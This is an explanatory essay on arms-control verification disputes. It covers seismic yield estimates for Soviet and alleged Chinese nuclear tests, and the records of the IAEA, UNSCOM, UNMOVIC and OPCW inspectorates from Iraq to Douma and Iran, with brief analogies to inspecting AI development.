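Limits on nuclear testing have produced several disputes of this kind. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of "likely" exceeding a limit on the size of underground tests, an accusation that depended largely on a correction for the rock under the test sites. In 2026 the United States accused China of a secret test, citing a tremor too weak for the international monitoring system to identify. Neither accusation has led to public proof of cheating, but the first helped delay a treaty for years.

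### How an explosion shows up on a seismograph

Underground nuclear explosions, like earthquakes, send out seismic waves. The fastest are P waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock as they pass through the Earth's interior. Rayleigh waves roll along the surface. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, divides monitoring into detecting an event, identifying it as a nuclear explosion, and estimating its size.

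Detection is the easiest of these. In 1985 instruments in Norway clearly recorded a Soviet test of a quarter of a kiloton from 3,800 kilometres away. (A kiloton is roughly the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 13.)

To identify a seismic event, seismologists first look at where it happened. More than 90 per cent of those in the Soviet Union were too deep or in too unlikely a place to be nuclear tests. For the rest, the shape of the signal helps distinguish explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outward on all sides and produces mainly P waves, while an earthquake, in which two blocks of rock slip past each other, also produces strong sideways shear waves. Mining blasts are harder to rule out because they push outward too. Mining companies usually fire their charges in quick succession, which can leave a recognisable pattern, but a blast without that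 pattern isn't necessarily nuclear.

A country can also muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. The cavity spreads the pressure over a wide area of wall, which can make the seismic signal up to 70 times smaller at low frequencies. Digging a big enough cavity in secret is not feasible for explosions above about 10 kilotons, so the method matters mostly for small tests.

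### From magnitude to yield

Seismologists estimate an explosion's energy, or yield, in two steps. They first calculate its body-wave magnitude, written m_b, from the P waves:

m_b = log₁₀(A/T) + B

A is the height of the largest early wave in nanometres, T is the length of one wave cycle in seconds, and B corrects for the distance to the station. Seismologists average the results from many stations and convert the magnitude into a yield, using past explosions of known size.

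The US government kept the constants in its conversion formula secret. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, published one for large explosions in hard rock at the American test site in Nevada, where Y is the yield in kilotons:

log₁₀ Y = 1.25 m_b − 4.95

For explosions in Nevada, the formula is m_b = 3.96 + 0.8 log₁₀ Y, where m_b is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons, so a 150-kiloton explosion should have a magnitude of 5.70. Because the scale is logarithmic, an error of only 0.1 in magnitude changes the yield estimate by a third.

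The formula works for Nevada, where hot rock deep under the test site absorbs much of the energy in P waves. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in eastern Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold rock that transmits these waves well. An explosion of the same size therefore registers a higher magnitude there, and seismologists call the difference the bias.

If the bias is 0.35, a 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan has a magnitude of 6.05 instead of 5.70. The Nevada formula then gives 1.25 × 6.05 − 4.95 = 2.61, the logarithm of about 410 kilotons. With a slope of 0.75 instead of 0.8, the estimate would be about 440 kilotons. Either way, a test exactly at a 150-kiloton limit looks like a large violation.

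The Americans had seen the Nevada formula overestimate the yield of one of their own explosions. In 1965 they set off an 80-kiloton device under an Alaskan island, and the formula put it at 300 kilotons.

### "Likely" violations

In 1974, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. The Senate had not approved it by 1976, when it was due to take effect, but both governments said they would keep to the limit.

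The US Air Force unit that monitored Soviet tests soon began reporting yields well over 150 kilotons. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the Carter administration protested privately and the Soviet government rejected the charge. In 1977 the unit's scientific advisers agreed unanimously that its estimates needed a correction for bias, but they recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested because they wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. Evernden and Marsh give the official correction as 0.2 and say the government never explained the choice.

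With a correction of 0.2, a 150-kiloton test still looked like 230 kilotons if the true bias was 0.35, and like 310 if it was 0.45. As is usual, the advisers had accepted more false alarms to get fewer false clearances. That balance may be prudent for warnings from an intelligence service that fears being surprised, but public accusations need a different one. From 1981 to 1990, the executive branch used the inflated estimates to publicly accuse the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

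The largest Soviet tests after the treaty had magnitudes of about 6.2. The Nevada formula gives very different yields for them depending on the bias:

| Assumed bias | Yield of a magnitude 6.2 test |
|---|---|
| None | 630 kilotons |
| 0.2, the official value from 1977 | 350 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 230 kilotons |
| 0.45 | 170 kilotons |

Evernden and Marsh argued for a bias of 0.45 at Semipalatinsk, but even with that correction they found that the five largest tests there averaged about 175 kilotons, above the 150-kiloton limit. They thought that a slightly larger bias, the local rock or a small error in the formula would account for the excess, and that the Soviets would have gained no technical advantage by testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150.

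Lynn Sykes of Columbia University and his colleagues estimated lower yields. Using their own station corrections and calibration, and a bias of 0.35, they calculated that the six largest tests averaged 153 kilotons based on P waves alone, and 150 when they included surface waves where available. So the seismologists who believed that the Soviets were complying disagreed about both the bias and the yields.

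They did agree that a few readings above the limit proved little. If a country sets off every device at exactly 150 kilotons, random error will put about half the estimates above 150. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates over the limit. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many came out over the limit.

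### Was the correction an excuse for cheating?

People who suspected the Soviets of cheating could reply that a large correction might explain away real violations. This worry was reasonable because nobody in the West had calibrated the Soviet site with an explosion of known yield, and most of the evidence for the bias was indirect.

The correction also affected the yield estimate for every test at the site. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 kilotons or below, and that three in a row had about one chance in 64,000 of all being measured that low. Those odds hold only for random errors, whereas an excessive correction would have lowered all the estimates together. The Office acknowledged this but pointed out that the Soviets could have exploited such an error only if it happened to favour them and they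 knew it did.

Those who suspected cheating could also point to the timing. For about two years after the treaty took effect, the largest tests at Semipalatinsk had magnitudes of 5.8 or less. Magnitudes then rose to 6.2, which implies roughly three times the yield. If the earlier tests had been at the limit, the later ones were far above it. But Soviet testers may have started well below the limit, or moved their larger tests to Semipalatinsk from Novaya Zemlya, their Arctic site. The Soviet Union also offered to let American scientists calibrate the Semipalatinsk site. That would have been a strange offer from a government that had been cheating there, because calibration would also have corrected the yield estimates for past tests.

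Several independent lines of evidence favoured the larger correction. Sykes and Ines Cifuentes had published averaged magnitudes for 33 Soviet explosions in 1984. Evernden and Marsh calculated each yield twice, once from P waves with the Nevada formula and once from Rayleigh waves, which stay near the surface and largely avoid the hot rock. The P-wave yields were three to four times as large. The two methods agreed if the bias was 0.35 at Novaya Zemlya and 0.45 at Semipalatinsk. P-wave travel times to a station at Semipalatinsk also indicated a bias of 0.45.

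Intelligence on Soviet missiles provided another check that did not rely on seismology. American analysts believed that new Soviet warheads had yields of 300 to 600 kilotons. The official correction put the five biggest relevant tests before the limit took effect at 600 to 800 kilotons, which matched no known warhead, while a bias of 0.35 put them at 400 to 500. The check works only if the Soviets tested those warheads at full yield, which Evernden and Marsh had to assume.

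The most persuasive findings probably came from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons and had little professional reason to want a test ban. Its studies found no evidence that the Soviets had broken the limit.

Officials who made the accusation sometimes argued as if uncertainty were evidence of guilt. American estimates at the time had a "factor of 2" uncertainty, meaning that 95 per cent of the measurements of a 150-kiloton test should fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Pentagon witness told senators that a test measured at 150 kilotons might, "with 95 percent probability", have a yield as high as 300 kilotons, which made an unlikely extreme sound almost certain. In 1988 the head of the US arms control agency said that the government could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and "that is why we say that it is likely" that the Soviets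 were violating the treaty. But a measurement that cannot distinguish compliance from cheating has a likelihood ratio of one, so it should not change how suspicious a government is.

### The joint experiment of 1988

President Reagan wanted to replace seismic estimates with an on-site method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. When the bomb goes off, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments measure how fast it shortens. A faster shock wave means a bigger explosion. The administration said the method was accurate to within a factor of 1.3. The Office of Technology Assessment replied that seismologists could match that accuracy if somebody calibrated the Soviet site, and that a method requiring a hole beside the bomb could never detect a secret test.

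In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site. In Nevada, CORRTEX, the Americans' preferred method, gave readings of about 155 and 163 kilotons, according to a *Washington Post* report that van der Vink and Paine cite. By those readings, the United States had apparently exceeded the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons.

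The State Department said that the explosion complied with the treaty, and it may well have. Dividing 163 by 1.3 gives 125, so a reading of 163 is consistent with a yield well below 150. Soviet tests with slightly high readings deserved the same allowance. The experiment can't show which method was more accurate, though, because the published accounts give no independent measurement of the bomb's yield.

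The American government refused to release the yield of the Soviet explosion, although van der Vink and Paine cite a sworn statement that Moscow had agreed to publication. Outside seismologists therefore could not use it to settle the argument about bias. They got some help in 1989, when a Soviet journal listed the yields of many past tests. A Norwegian station had measured one type of regional wave from four of the more recent tests, and all four measurements agreed with the listed yields to within a factor of 1.3. Four is a small sample, but the measurements agreed this closely even though the signals were weak and the station was far from the test site.

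In February 1990 the Bush administration stopped calling the violations "likely" and wrote only that "past evidence suggested" some had occurred. By then the two governments had negotiated new verification protocols, and on 25 September the Senate unanimously consented to ratification.

### Was the dispute mainly political?

Van der Vink and Paine argue that the Reagan and Bush administrations wanted to continue testing and used doubts about verifying the 150-kiloton limit as a pretext to put off talks on a complete ban.

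The best evidence that officials' doubts were not purely technical is that those who complained about a lack of data repeatedly turned data down. In 1987 members of Congress proposed putting 12 American seismic stations in the Soviet Union. The Soviets seemed willing, but the White House rejected the plan while criticising seismologists for having no hard data from Soviet territory. A Pentagon official who had just left the administration wrote in 1988 that some colleagues welcomed CORRTEX's limitations because time spent on it would delay a complete ban.

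Supporters of a complete ban also had political reasons for leaving the treaty unratified. President Carter withdrew it from the Senate partly because opponents might have used a debate there to attach conditions that would block a wider agreement.

The technical problem was still real, at least in the 1970s. Nobody knew the bias precisely, and the first estimates, which didn't correct for it, were badly wrong. The argument that the problem had been solved by the late 1980s also rests on fewer independent sources than it seems to. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, and Sykes had sat on its advisory panel. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had arranged its own seismic stations near the Soviet test site. Livermore's agreement matters so much because it came from outside this group.

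By 1990 the governments had more data and the Cold War was ending, so the timing of the settlement doesn't favor either explanation. On balance, geology explains how the accusation began, and politics explains why it lasted 13 years after the government's own advisers had identified the error.

The treaty's design made the delay worse. It required each country to hand over yields and other data for calibrating its test sites, but only after ratification. Senators hesitated to ratify because they doubted the estimates, which were uncertain partly because this data was missing. The countries exchanged the data in June 1988, more than 12 years after the limit took effect.

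### A tremor in the Arctic, 1997

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans nuclear explosions of any size. On 16 August 1997, less than a year after Russia and the United States signed it, seismic stations recorded a tremor of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya. American intelligence had noticed activity at the Russian test site there, and the press soon learned that officials suspected a nuclear explosion. Russia said the tremor was an earthquake.

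Seismologists who used more stations placed the tremor under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres from the test site. They also found that a weaker tremor, apparently an aftershock, had occurred in about the same place some four hours later. In November, after a review by outside experts, the CIA announced that the event had not been nuclear.

By then both sides of the American debate were citing the false alarm. Opponents of the treaty said the weeks of confusion showed that nobody could verify a ban on small tests, while supporters answered that seismologists had located a small event and cleared Russia. The Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. The false alarm probably changed few votes, since senators also worried about whether American warheads would remain reliable without testing. Still, opponents had used a mistake by national intelligence officials to argue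 against an international monitoring system that had helped correct it.

### Lop Nur, 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had used decoupling to hide its testing and was preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes this as the first direct U.S. accusation that China had violated the 1996 treaty.

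Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, presented the evidence 11 days later. He said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event from Lop Nur, China's main test site, about 450 miles away. According to WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but "a singular explosion". He presumably said "singular" to rule out a mining blast, which uses a series of charges.

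Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reported that the station belongs to the international network run by the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna. The organization's head, Robert Floyd, confirmed in a statement the same day that the network had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart (CTBTO, 2026). The coordinates in the statement are about 60 kilometres apart, though locations for such weak signals are rough. The network can identify events consistent with nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these were far below that. Floyd concluded that the data alone could not establish the cause.

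China called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume testing. President Trump had said the previous October that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno had mentioned this just before accusing China.

NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, also found a small signal from the area at the right time. The signal's P waves were strong compared with its shear waves, which can indicate an explosion. But earthquakes can show the same pattern, especially in data from only one good station. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

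Decoupling makes the claim harder to test. According to a 2012 study by the US National Academies, which Liang cites, a cavity in hard rock reduces an explosion's apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. China's past tests at Lop Nur were in granite and other rock. A decoupled 300-ton test there would look like an explosion of only 8 to 15 tons. The study also said that a tester would have trouble predicting how much the cavity would reduce the apparent yield.

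Small tremors are common in this part of China, so a weak signal from the region is not remarkable in itself. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform*, searched the network's recordings of a wide area around the site over three days in June 2020 for signals resembling those of known events. The official bulletin listed one event there in that time, about 80 minutes after the disputed ones and too strong to be the alleged test. Kitov's program found 30 possible events, 12 of them on 22 June. Most fell within the same nine hours of the day, which suggests that mines and other industry caused them. No analyst has yet reviewed these detections, and Kitov doesn't examine the disputed signals.

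Rival governments tend to keep their initial views when the evidence is this weak. If, for illustration, a secret test would produce such a signal three times as often as an innocent cause would, a government that put the chance of a test at 5 per cent should raise its estimate only to 14 per cent, while one that began at 60 per cent should go to 82. The first would still find the accusation far-fetched, and the second would think it nearly proved.

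The United States has since tried to improve its detection of low-yield nuclear tests by setting off conventional explosives underground on 30 September 2026 (*US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, The Straits Times, 2026). Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026) reports that the explosion, in a tunnel, imitated a decoupled, or muffled, nuclear test. The results may help analysts to recognise such a test, but applying them to Lop Nur will require a judgement about how the rock there differs. The trouble over Semipalatinsk began with the same kind of judgement.

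### Agreeing on a detection limit beforehand

Every monitoring system has a limit below which its results are unreliable. Whether such a result damages the regime depends largely on what the parties agreed beforehand.

The Nixon and Ford administrations knowingly accepted a factor-of-2 uncertainty in their yield estimates. They reasoned that they would detect repeated tests above the limit, and that a single undetected one would give the Soviets little military benefit. The treaty's negotiators also allowed for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year. The Reagan administration, however, considered the same uncertainty unacceptable. The new standard for acceptable accuracy became a factor of 1.3, the same figure the administration claimed for CORRTEX. The earlier administrations' acceptance did not bind Reagan's, especially while the treaty remained unratified.

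The 1996 treaty leaves a wider gap because it bans every nuclear explosion, however small, while its monitors can confidently identify only those above about 500 tonnes. The Office of Technology Assessment foresaw this in 1988 and argued that a complete ban could still be worthwhile if its advantages outweighed the tests that might go undetected. Governments disagree about how much those tests matter. According to the National Academies, explosions under 100 tons are useful mainly for safety tests and simple low-yield weapons, while explosions between 100 tons and a kiloton could help a country improve its warhead designs.

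Governments that have accepted the gap in detection will read Floyd's statement as a description of the system working as intended, but those that haven't will read it as an admission that China could test in secret. Publishing the limit was honest and kept the organization from endorsing a verdict it couldn't support, but it could not settle the dispute.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty provides for on-site inspections, which might resolve an ambiguous measurement. Inspectors can miss things, as they did in Iraq before 1991, but at China's Lop Nur test site they could look for a cavity or radioactive traces. They can't go until the treaty enters into force, which requires nine more countries to ratify it, including China and the United States. If a government resumes testing because it suspects a rival, it will make those ratifications less likely, and so also the inspections that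 could show whether its suspicion was right. An accusation of hidden AI training could go unresolved for the same reason if the accused country had not yet agreed to inspections.

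## A missed programme and a compromised inspectorate: lessons from Iraq

Inspectors on the ground can look for things that a distant seismograph cannot detect, but they can fail too. Before 1991 the IAEA checked the nuclear sites that Iraq had declared and found nothing wrong, while thousands of people worked on a secret bomb programme. In early 1999, newspapers reported that American intelligence had used a different inspectorate, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government.

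Governments gave the IAEA more powers after it missed Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, but they replaced UNSCOM after its independence was compromised. This suggests that an inspectorate can survive incompetence but not bias, although the two bodies also worked in very different political circumstances.

### A quarter of the site

Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which all but five members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. It had to declare all its nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors did accounting checks at agreed "strategic points" in the declared plants.

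IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, twice a year to check two reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) reports that these occupied not much more than a quarter of the site. The centre had more than 80 other structures, which routine inspectors had no right to enter, and a high bank of earth hid many of them. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, quotes Dimitri Perricos, who led the first inspection after the 1991 Gulf War, as saying that Iraq had done most of its secret development work in an area that safeguards inspectors had never visited.

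The inspectors' findings were correct for the material Iraq had declared. Fischer (1997), in *History of the IAEA*, reports that after the war they accounted for all the material that had been under safeguards. Iraq had used other uranium for its secret programme, so its declared accounts still balanced. But Hymans (2014) notes that just before the war the agency had called Iraq's compliance "exemplary", a much broader claim than its checks could support.

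Another rule left even the declared material poorly guarded. The IAEA assumed that a country would need 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium to build its first bomb. Iraq had more than that in total, but less at each of its two reactors. The agency set the number of visits for each reactor separately, so inspectors came only twice a year. If it had added the two stocks together, they would have come at least four times. In 1995 Iraq admitted planning to seize all this fuel for a single bomb. Four visits a year would have exposed the seizure within three months instead of six, though they would not have revealed the undeclared plants.

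The IAEA had the power to demand a "special inspection" anywhere in the country, but it had never used this power at an undeclared site. It had little idea where to look, because governments were reluctant to share intelligence that might reveal their sources. In *Timeline Iraq*, Baute (2004) blames the whole international community for assuming that treaty members would keep their promises. Baute ran the agency's Iraq office, so he had a reason to spread the blame, but governments had designed the system on that assumption.

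### How inspectors found the programme

Iraq's invasion of Kuwait led to the programme's discovery. After an American-led coalition drove Iraq out, the Security Council ordered it in April 1991 to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear inspections, and the new UNSCOM handled the rest. Inspectors could now go anywhere without notice.

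An Iraqi defector had described a programme to enrich uranium with electromagnets, a method the United States had abandoned after the Second World War. Machines called calutrons fire a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of lighter atoms more sharply. The path of uranium-235, the kind needed for bombs, has a radius only about 0.6 per cent smaller than that of the common uranium-238, so separating them takes huge magnets and a great deal of electricity.

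The first team arrived in May and found stripped buildings and signs of burned records. Iraq said it had been making transformers at another site, Tarmiya, but the team noticed that the electricity supply there was far larger than that work would need. Soon after the team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. Veterans of the wartime American calutron project studied pictures of the Tarmiya buildings, and the discs turned out to be magnets.

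In June a second team went to the military camp where the discs had gone. Iraqi officers kept it out for three days, and by then the equipment had disappeared. The inspectors then went unannounced to another camp. While officers argued with them at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with equipment.

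On 7 July Iraq admitted working on three enrichment methods, and soon revealed nearly 400 tonnes of undeclared natural uranium. In September inspectors seized documents about the bomb design, and Iraqi officials held the inspectors in a car park for four days.

Access alone would probably not have been enough, because Iraq had stripped the sites before the inspectors arrived. They also needed intelligence about where to go next. UNSCOM came to need the same kind of help, which later caused much of its trouble.

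### Wider powers and a test in North Korea

Some critics wanted to take safeguards away from the IAEA, but governments chose to strengthen it. In 1992 its board confirmed the agency's right to carry out special inspections and agreed that it could receive national intelligence.

The IAEA also adopted environmental sampling, which it had tried in Iraq. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth and send it to a laboratory, where analysts look for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. The mix of isotopes in a particle can show whether somebody has enriched uranium or processed spent fuel nearby. Removing all of these particles is much harder than removing a machine, which an operator can do overnight.

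In 1993 the agency began "Programme 93+2", named for the two years it was supposed to take. The board approved the measures that needed no new legal authority in 1995. A committee took 55 meetings to draft the rest as the Model Additional Protocol, which the board approved in May 1997. A country that accepts the protocol has to describe every building on its nuclear sites, and inspectors may check those descriptions. It also has to declare places that make equipment such as centrifuge parts, even if they hold no nuclear material. Several European governments had objected that the proposals were intrusive and would put commercial secrets at risk.

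The new approach was tested in North Korea before the protocol existed. In May 1992 North Korea declared less than 100 grams of plutonium and said it had separated all of it in a single operation in 1990. The IAEA's samples indicated several operations. According to an IAEA statement, the declared plutonium did not match the nuclear waste North Korea had shown, which implied that there was more of both. The analysis did not establish whether grams or kilograms of plutonium were missing.

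American satellite photographs showed two apparent waste stores that North Korea had disguised, partly by planting trees. Samples from them might have settled the question. When the agency demanded a special inspection in February 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The Security Council only invited it to comply. In 1994, North Korea unloaded its reactor's fuel in a way that destroyed the evidence of how much plutonium it could have made.

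This time the IAEA had caught a false declaration within months, but it still could not make North Korea open the buildings. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) concedes that the agency never had a complete picture of the programme. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. The additional powers had made the agency better at detecting cheating, but enforcement still depended on governments.

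### Two eavesdropping operations

UNSCOM relied on experts lent and paid by governments, and Iraq had long complained that some were spies. On 6 January 1999, *Annan Suspicious Of UNSCOM Role* (Gellman, 1999) reported that the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, had seen convincing evidence that inspectors had helped the United States eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. His spokesman rejected this account of Annan's views the same day (United Nations, *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM*, 1999).

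Later reports described two operations. In the first, inspectors used commercial scanners to intercept radio messages from the Iraqi security forces who were hiding weapons material. UNSCOM's leaders knew about this and had asked for American help. American officials confirmed the operation, and Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* describes how the United States passed on the intercepts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. Officials called the extra material a windfall, since the same units guarded Saddam Hussein. According to press reports, the United States used it to help choose bombing targets in Iraq in December 1998.

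The second operation, if the reports are right, was a much clearer abuse. In 1996 UNSCOM began sending pictures from its monitoring cameras to Baghdad through radio relay stations. Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.*, reported that the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives and had hidden antennas in them to intercept ordinary Iraqi military communications. Those communications had little to do with banned weapons, and UNSCOM's two successive chairmen were not told about the interception.

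This account comes from anonymous officials and classified documents. The American government would neither confirm nor deny it, but stopped repeating an earlier denial that it had put its own agents on the teams. Richard Butler, the chairman, reportedly told associates that if it was true, "Rolf Ekeus and I have been played for suckers". Ekeus, his predecessor and the first chairman, doubted the story because Iraqi technicians often took the relay stations apart and should have found the antennas.

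The officials told Gellman that they had considered the risk of discrediting arms inspections but thought discovery unlikely and the intelligence worth it. They seem to have been too confident. An Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed the transmissions and guessed their purpose, and by May 1997 British intelligence had intercepted the agent's report.

### Building a new inspectorate

UNSCOM never returned to Iraq after the December bombing. In March 1999 a UN panel recommended inspections that were "if anything, more intrusive", but wanted UN employees to do the work wherever possible, according to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. Fourteen of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, so it was hardly hostile to the inspectors. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission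 (UNMOVIC).

United Nations (2000) published the new body's organisational plan, which changed who employed the inspectors and who could see their information.

| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Mainly experts on loan from governments | Mainly UN employees, forbidden to take instructions from any government |
| Pay | Mainly from their own governments | From the UN, using part of Iraq's oil revenue |
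| Intelligence | Washington kept some of what the inspectors' operations collected | Governments could supply it but were to get none back |

The chairman and one office were to receive all intelligence from governments. The plan allowed the inspectors to ask follow-up questions, from which a government could learn something, but otherwise "the flow of intelligence must be one-way only". Experts paid by their governments could take part only in special circumstances and with the chairman's approval.

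Iraq's oil paid for the inspections of Iraq, but Iraq could not choose its inspectors or cancel their contract. The inspectors therefore had less reason to be lenient than auditors who are hired and paid by the companies they audit. AI evaluators who depend on a developer for access or income usually have less protection against pressure to be lenient.

A drawback of the new rules was that UNSCOM's remaining professional staff had to reapply for their jobs, when about two-thirds of the staff had already left. The rules alone also did not get inspectors back into Iraq, which kept them out until November 2002.

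### Right and disbelieved, 2002–03

When inspectors returned, the United States and Britain were preparing for war and said that Iraq had resumed its weapons programmes. On 7 March 2003, after more than 200 nuclear inspections, the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the agency had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme and asked for more time. UNMOVIC had found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons either, though it could not account for some old ones.

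The invasion began less than two weeks later. The American-led team that searched the country afterwards found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme. The inspectors had largely been right, but David Kay, the team's first leader, said, "We were all wrong." Kay had led the IAEA inspectors in the car park in 1991.

The IAEA's failure before 1991 gave sceptics a weak reason to doubt it. The earlier inspectors had visited a quarter of one site twice a year, while those of 2003 could go anywhere and take samples. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, points out that the inspections of the 1990s had also uncovered far more than outside intelligence agencies had suspected. Officials could conclude from this either that inspections worked or that Iraq was always hiding more than anyone knew.

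Suppose a government thought there was an 80 per cent chance that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. If it thought inspectors would find a real programme three times in four, a clean result should lower its estimate to 50 per cent. If it thought they would find one only one time in ten, the same result should lower its estimate only to 78 per cent. People who believed that inspections did not work therefore had little reason to change their minds when inspectors found nothing.

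Baute offers two further explanations. Four years without inspections had left governments with satellite pictures and defectors' stories that nobody could check on the ground. The IAEA had also explained its earlier successes in dull technical reports, and many officials who had read them had since changed jobs. But perhaps neither better publicity nor any finding could have prevented the war. In ElBaradei's memoir, *The Age of Deception*, an Iraqi official tells him that the war is "a done deal" whatever they do.

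### Was it the scandal or the great powers?

The spying reports cannot explain why UNSCOM lost access to Iraq. Iraq had stopped UNSCOM's inspections in August 1998 and its monitoring in October, months before the reports appeared in January 1999. Iraq also barred the IAEA's weapons inspectors, who were not at the centre of the spying scandal. The Security Council was already divided. Russia, France and China wanted to lift economic sanctions, while the United States and Britain insisted that Iraq disarm first.

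The great powers' interests also help explain why the IAEA did so well after 1991. Iraq had just lost a war, and the Council was unusually united. Fischer doubts that it would have agreed to disarm Iraq if the Cold War had continued. By the time North Korea refused inspectors, two years later, that unity had weakened.

Even UNMOVIC's design was partly a bargain over sanctions. According to the Washington Institute, the United States helped soften the proposal to meet French and Russian concerns. The Arms Control Association's *UN Resolution 1284* records that the Council approved it by 11 votes to none, but Russia, France and China were still among the four members that abstained.

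Yet a dispute over sanctions alone would not have required one-way intelligence sharing or inspectors on the UN payroll. Those rules directly addressed the complaint about spying. The scandal therefore probably helped to rule out UNSCOM's return, while great-power politics determined when any inspectors could go back.

The two kinds of failure also affect the inspected country differently. When inspectors miss a violation, other governments want them to have more access, and an honest country loses only some privacy. But if inspectors pass information to a hostile government, even an honest country has a reason to keep them out, especially if that government may use the information to bomb it. A country's refusal to admit inspectors is then weaker evidence that it is hiding a violation.

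There were also practical reasons to treat the two bodies differently. The IAEA was a permanent agency with work in many countries, whereas UNSCOM existed only to disarm Iraq and was easier to replace. In Iraq, the IAEA resumed yearly checks of the remaining declared uranium while its weapons inspectors were still shut out. We can't tell from one success and one collapse how much each of these differences mattered.

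### Leaked documents from the Douma inquiry

Another inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), has since survived an accusation of bias. It checks compliance with the global ban on chemical weapons. In 2018 it investigated a suspected chemical attack that killed more than 40 people in Douma, a Syrian town then under rebel control. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites in response before the inspectors arrived.

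In March 2019 the OPCW reported reasonable grounds to believe that somebody had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. Two months later an internal assessment by one of its inspectors, Ian Henderson, leaked. Henderson thought it more likely that people had placed the two gas cylinders by hand than that an aircraft had dropped them, which would suggest someone had staged the attack. In a leaked email, a second inspector complained that managers had misrepresented the team's findings in a draft report.

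Russia and Syria said the documents proved that the OPCW had bent to Western pressure. The OPCW replied that Henderson's work was not part of the official inquiry's conclusions, and its own investigation found that the two men had broken confidentiality rules. That finding did not answer their technical argument, which another OPCW team addressed in January 2023 after consulting outside specialists and considering whether the scene had been staged. The team concluded that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders. The later inquiry is better evidence about what happened, though sceptics could object that the same organisation had again judged its own work.

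The leaks damaged the OPCW's standing with governments and commentators who already distrusted it, but most member states continued to support it. In April 2021 they voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's voting rights over other chemical attacks. Russia could not veto that decision, as it could have in the Security Council. The OPCW was also a permanent body, and nobody had shown that a government had secretly taken over its equipment. Its survival shows that an inspectorate can withstand an accusation of bias, but not that it could withstand proof as damaging as the reports about UNSCOM.

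The OPCW might have limited the damage by publishing the disagreement alongside the original report. Readers could then have weighed Henderson's argument against the reasons for rejecting it. Because the argument was leaked instead, the OPCW also had to explain why it had kept it private.

### Iran keeps inspectors out

The IAEA is now losing access in Iran, though not because it missed a programme. On 12 June 2025 its board found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later joined in bombing Iranian nuclear sites. Iranian officials accused the agency of helping to justify the strikes, and Iran suspended cooperation with it.

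Inspectors have not visited the bombed sites since, and a second war that began in February 2026 damaged more facilities. In October the agency's current head, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that Iran was legally obliged to grant access, as Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported. By November the agency was asking for "incremental steps", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

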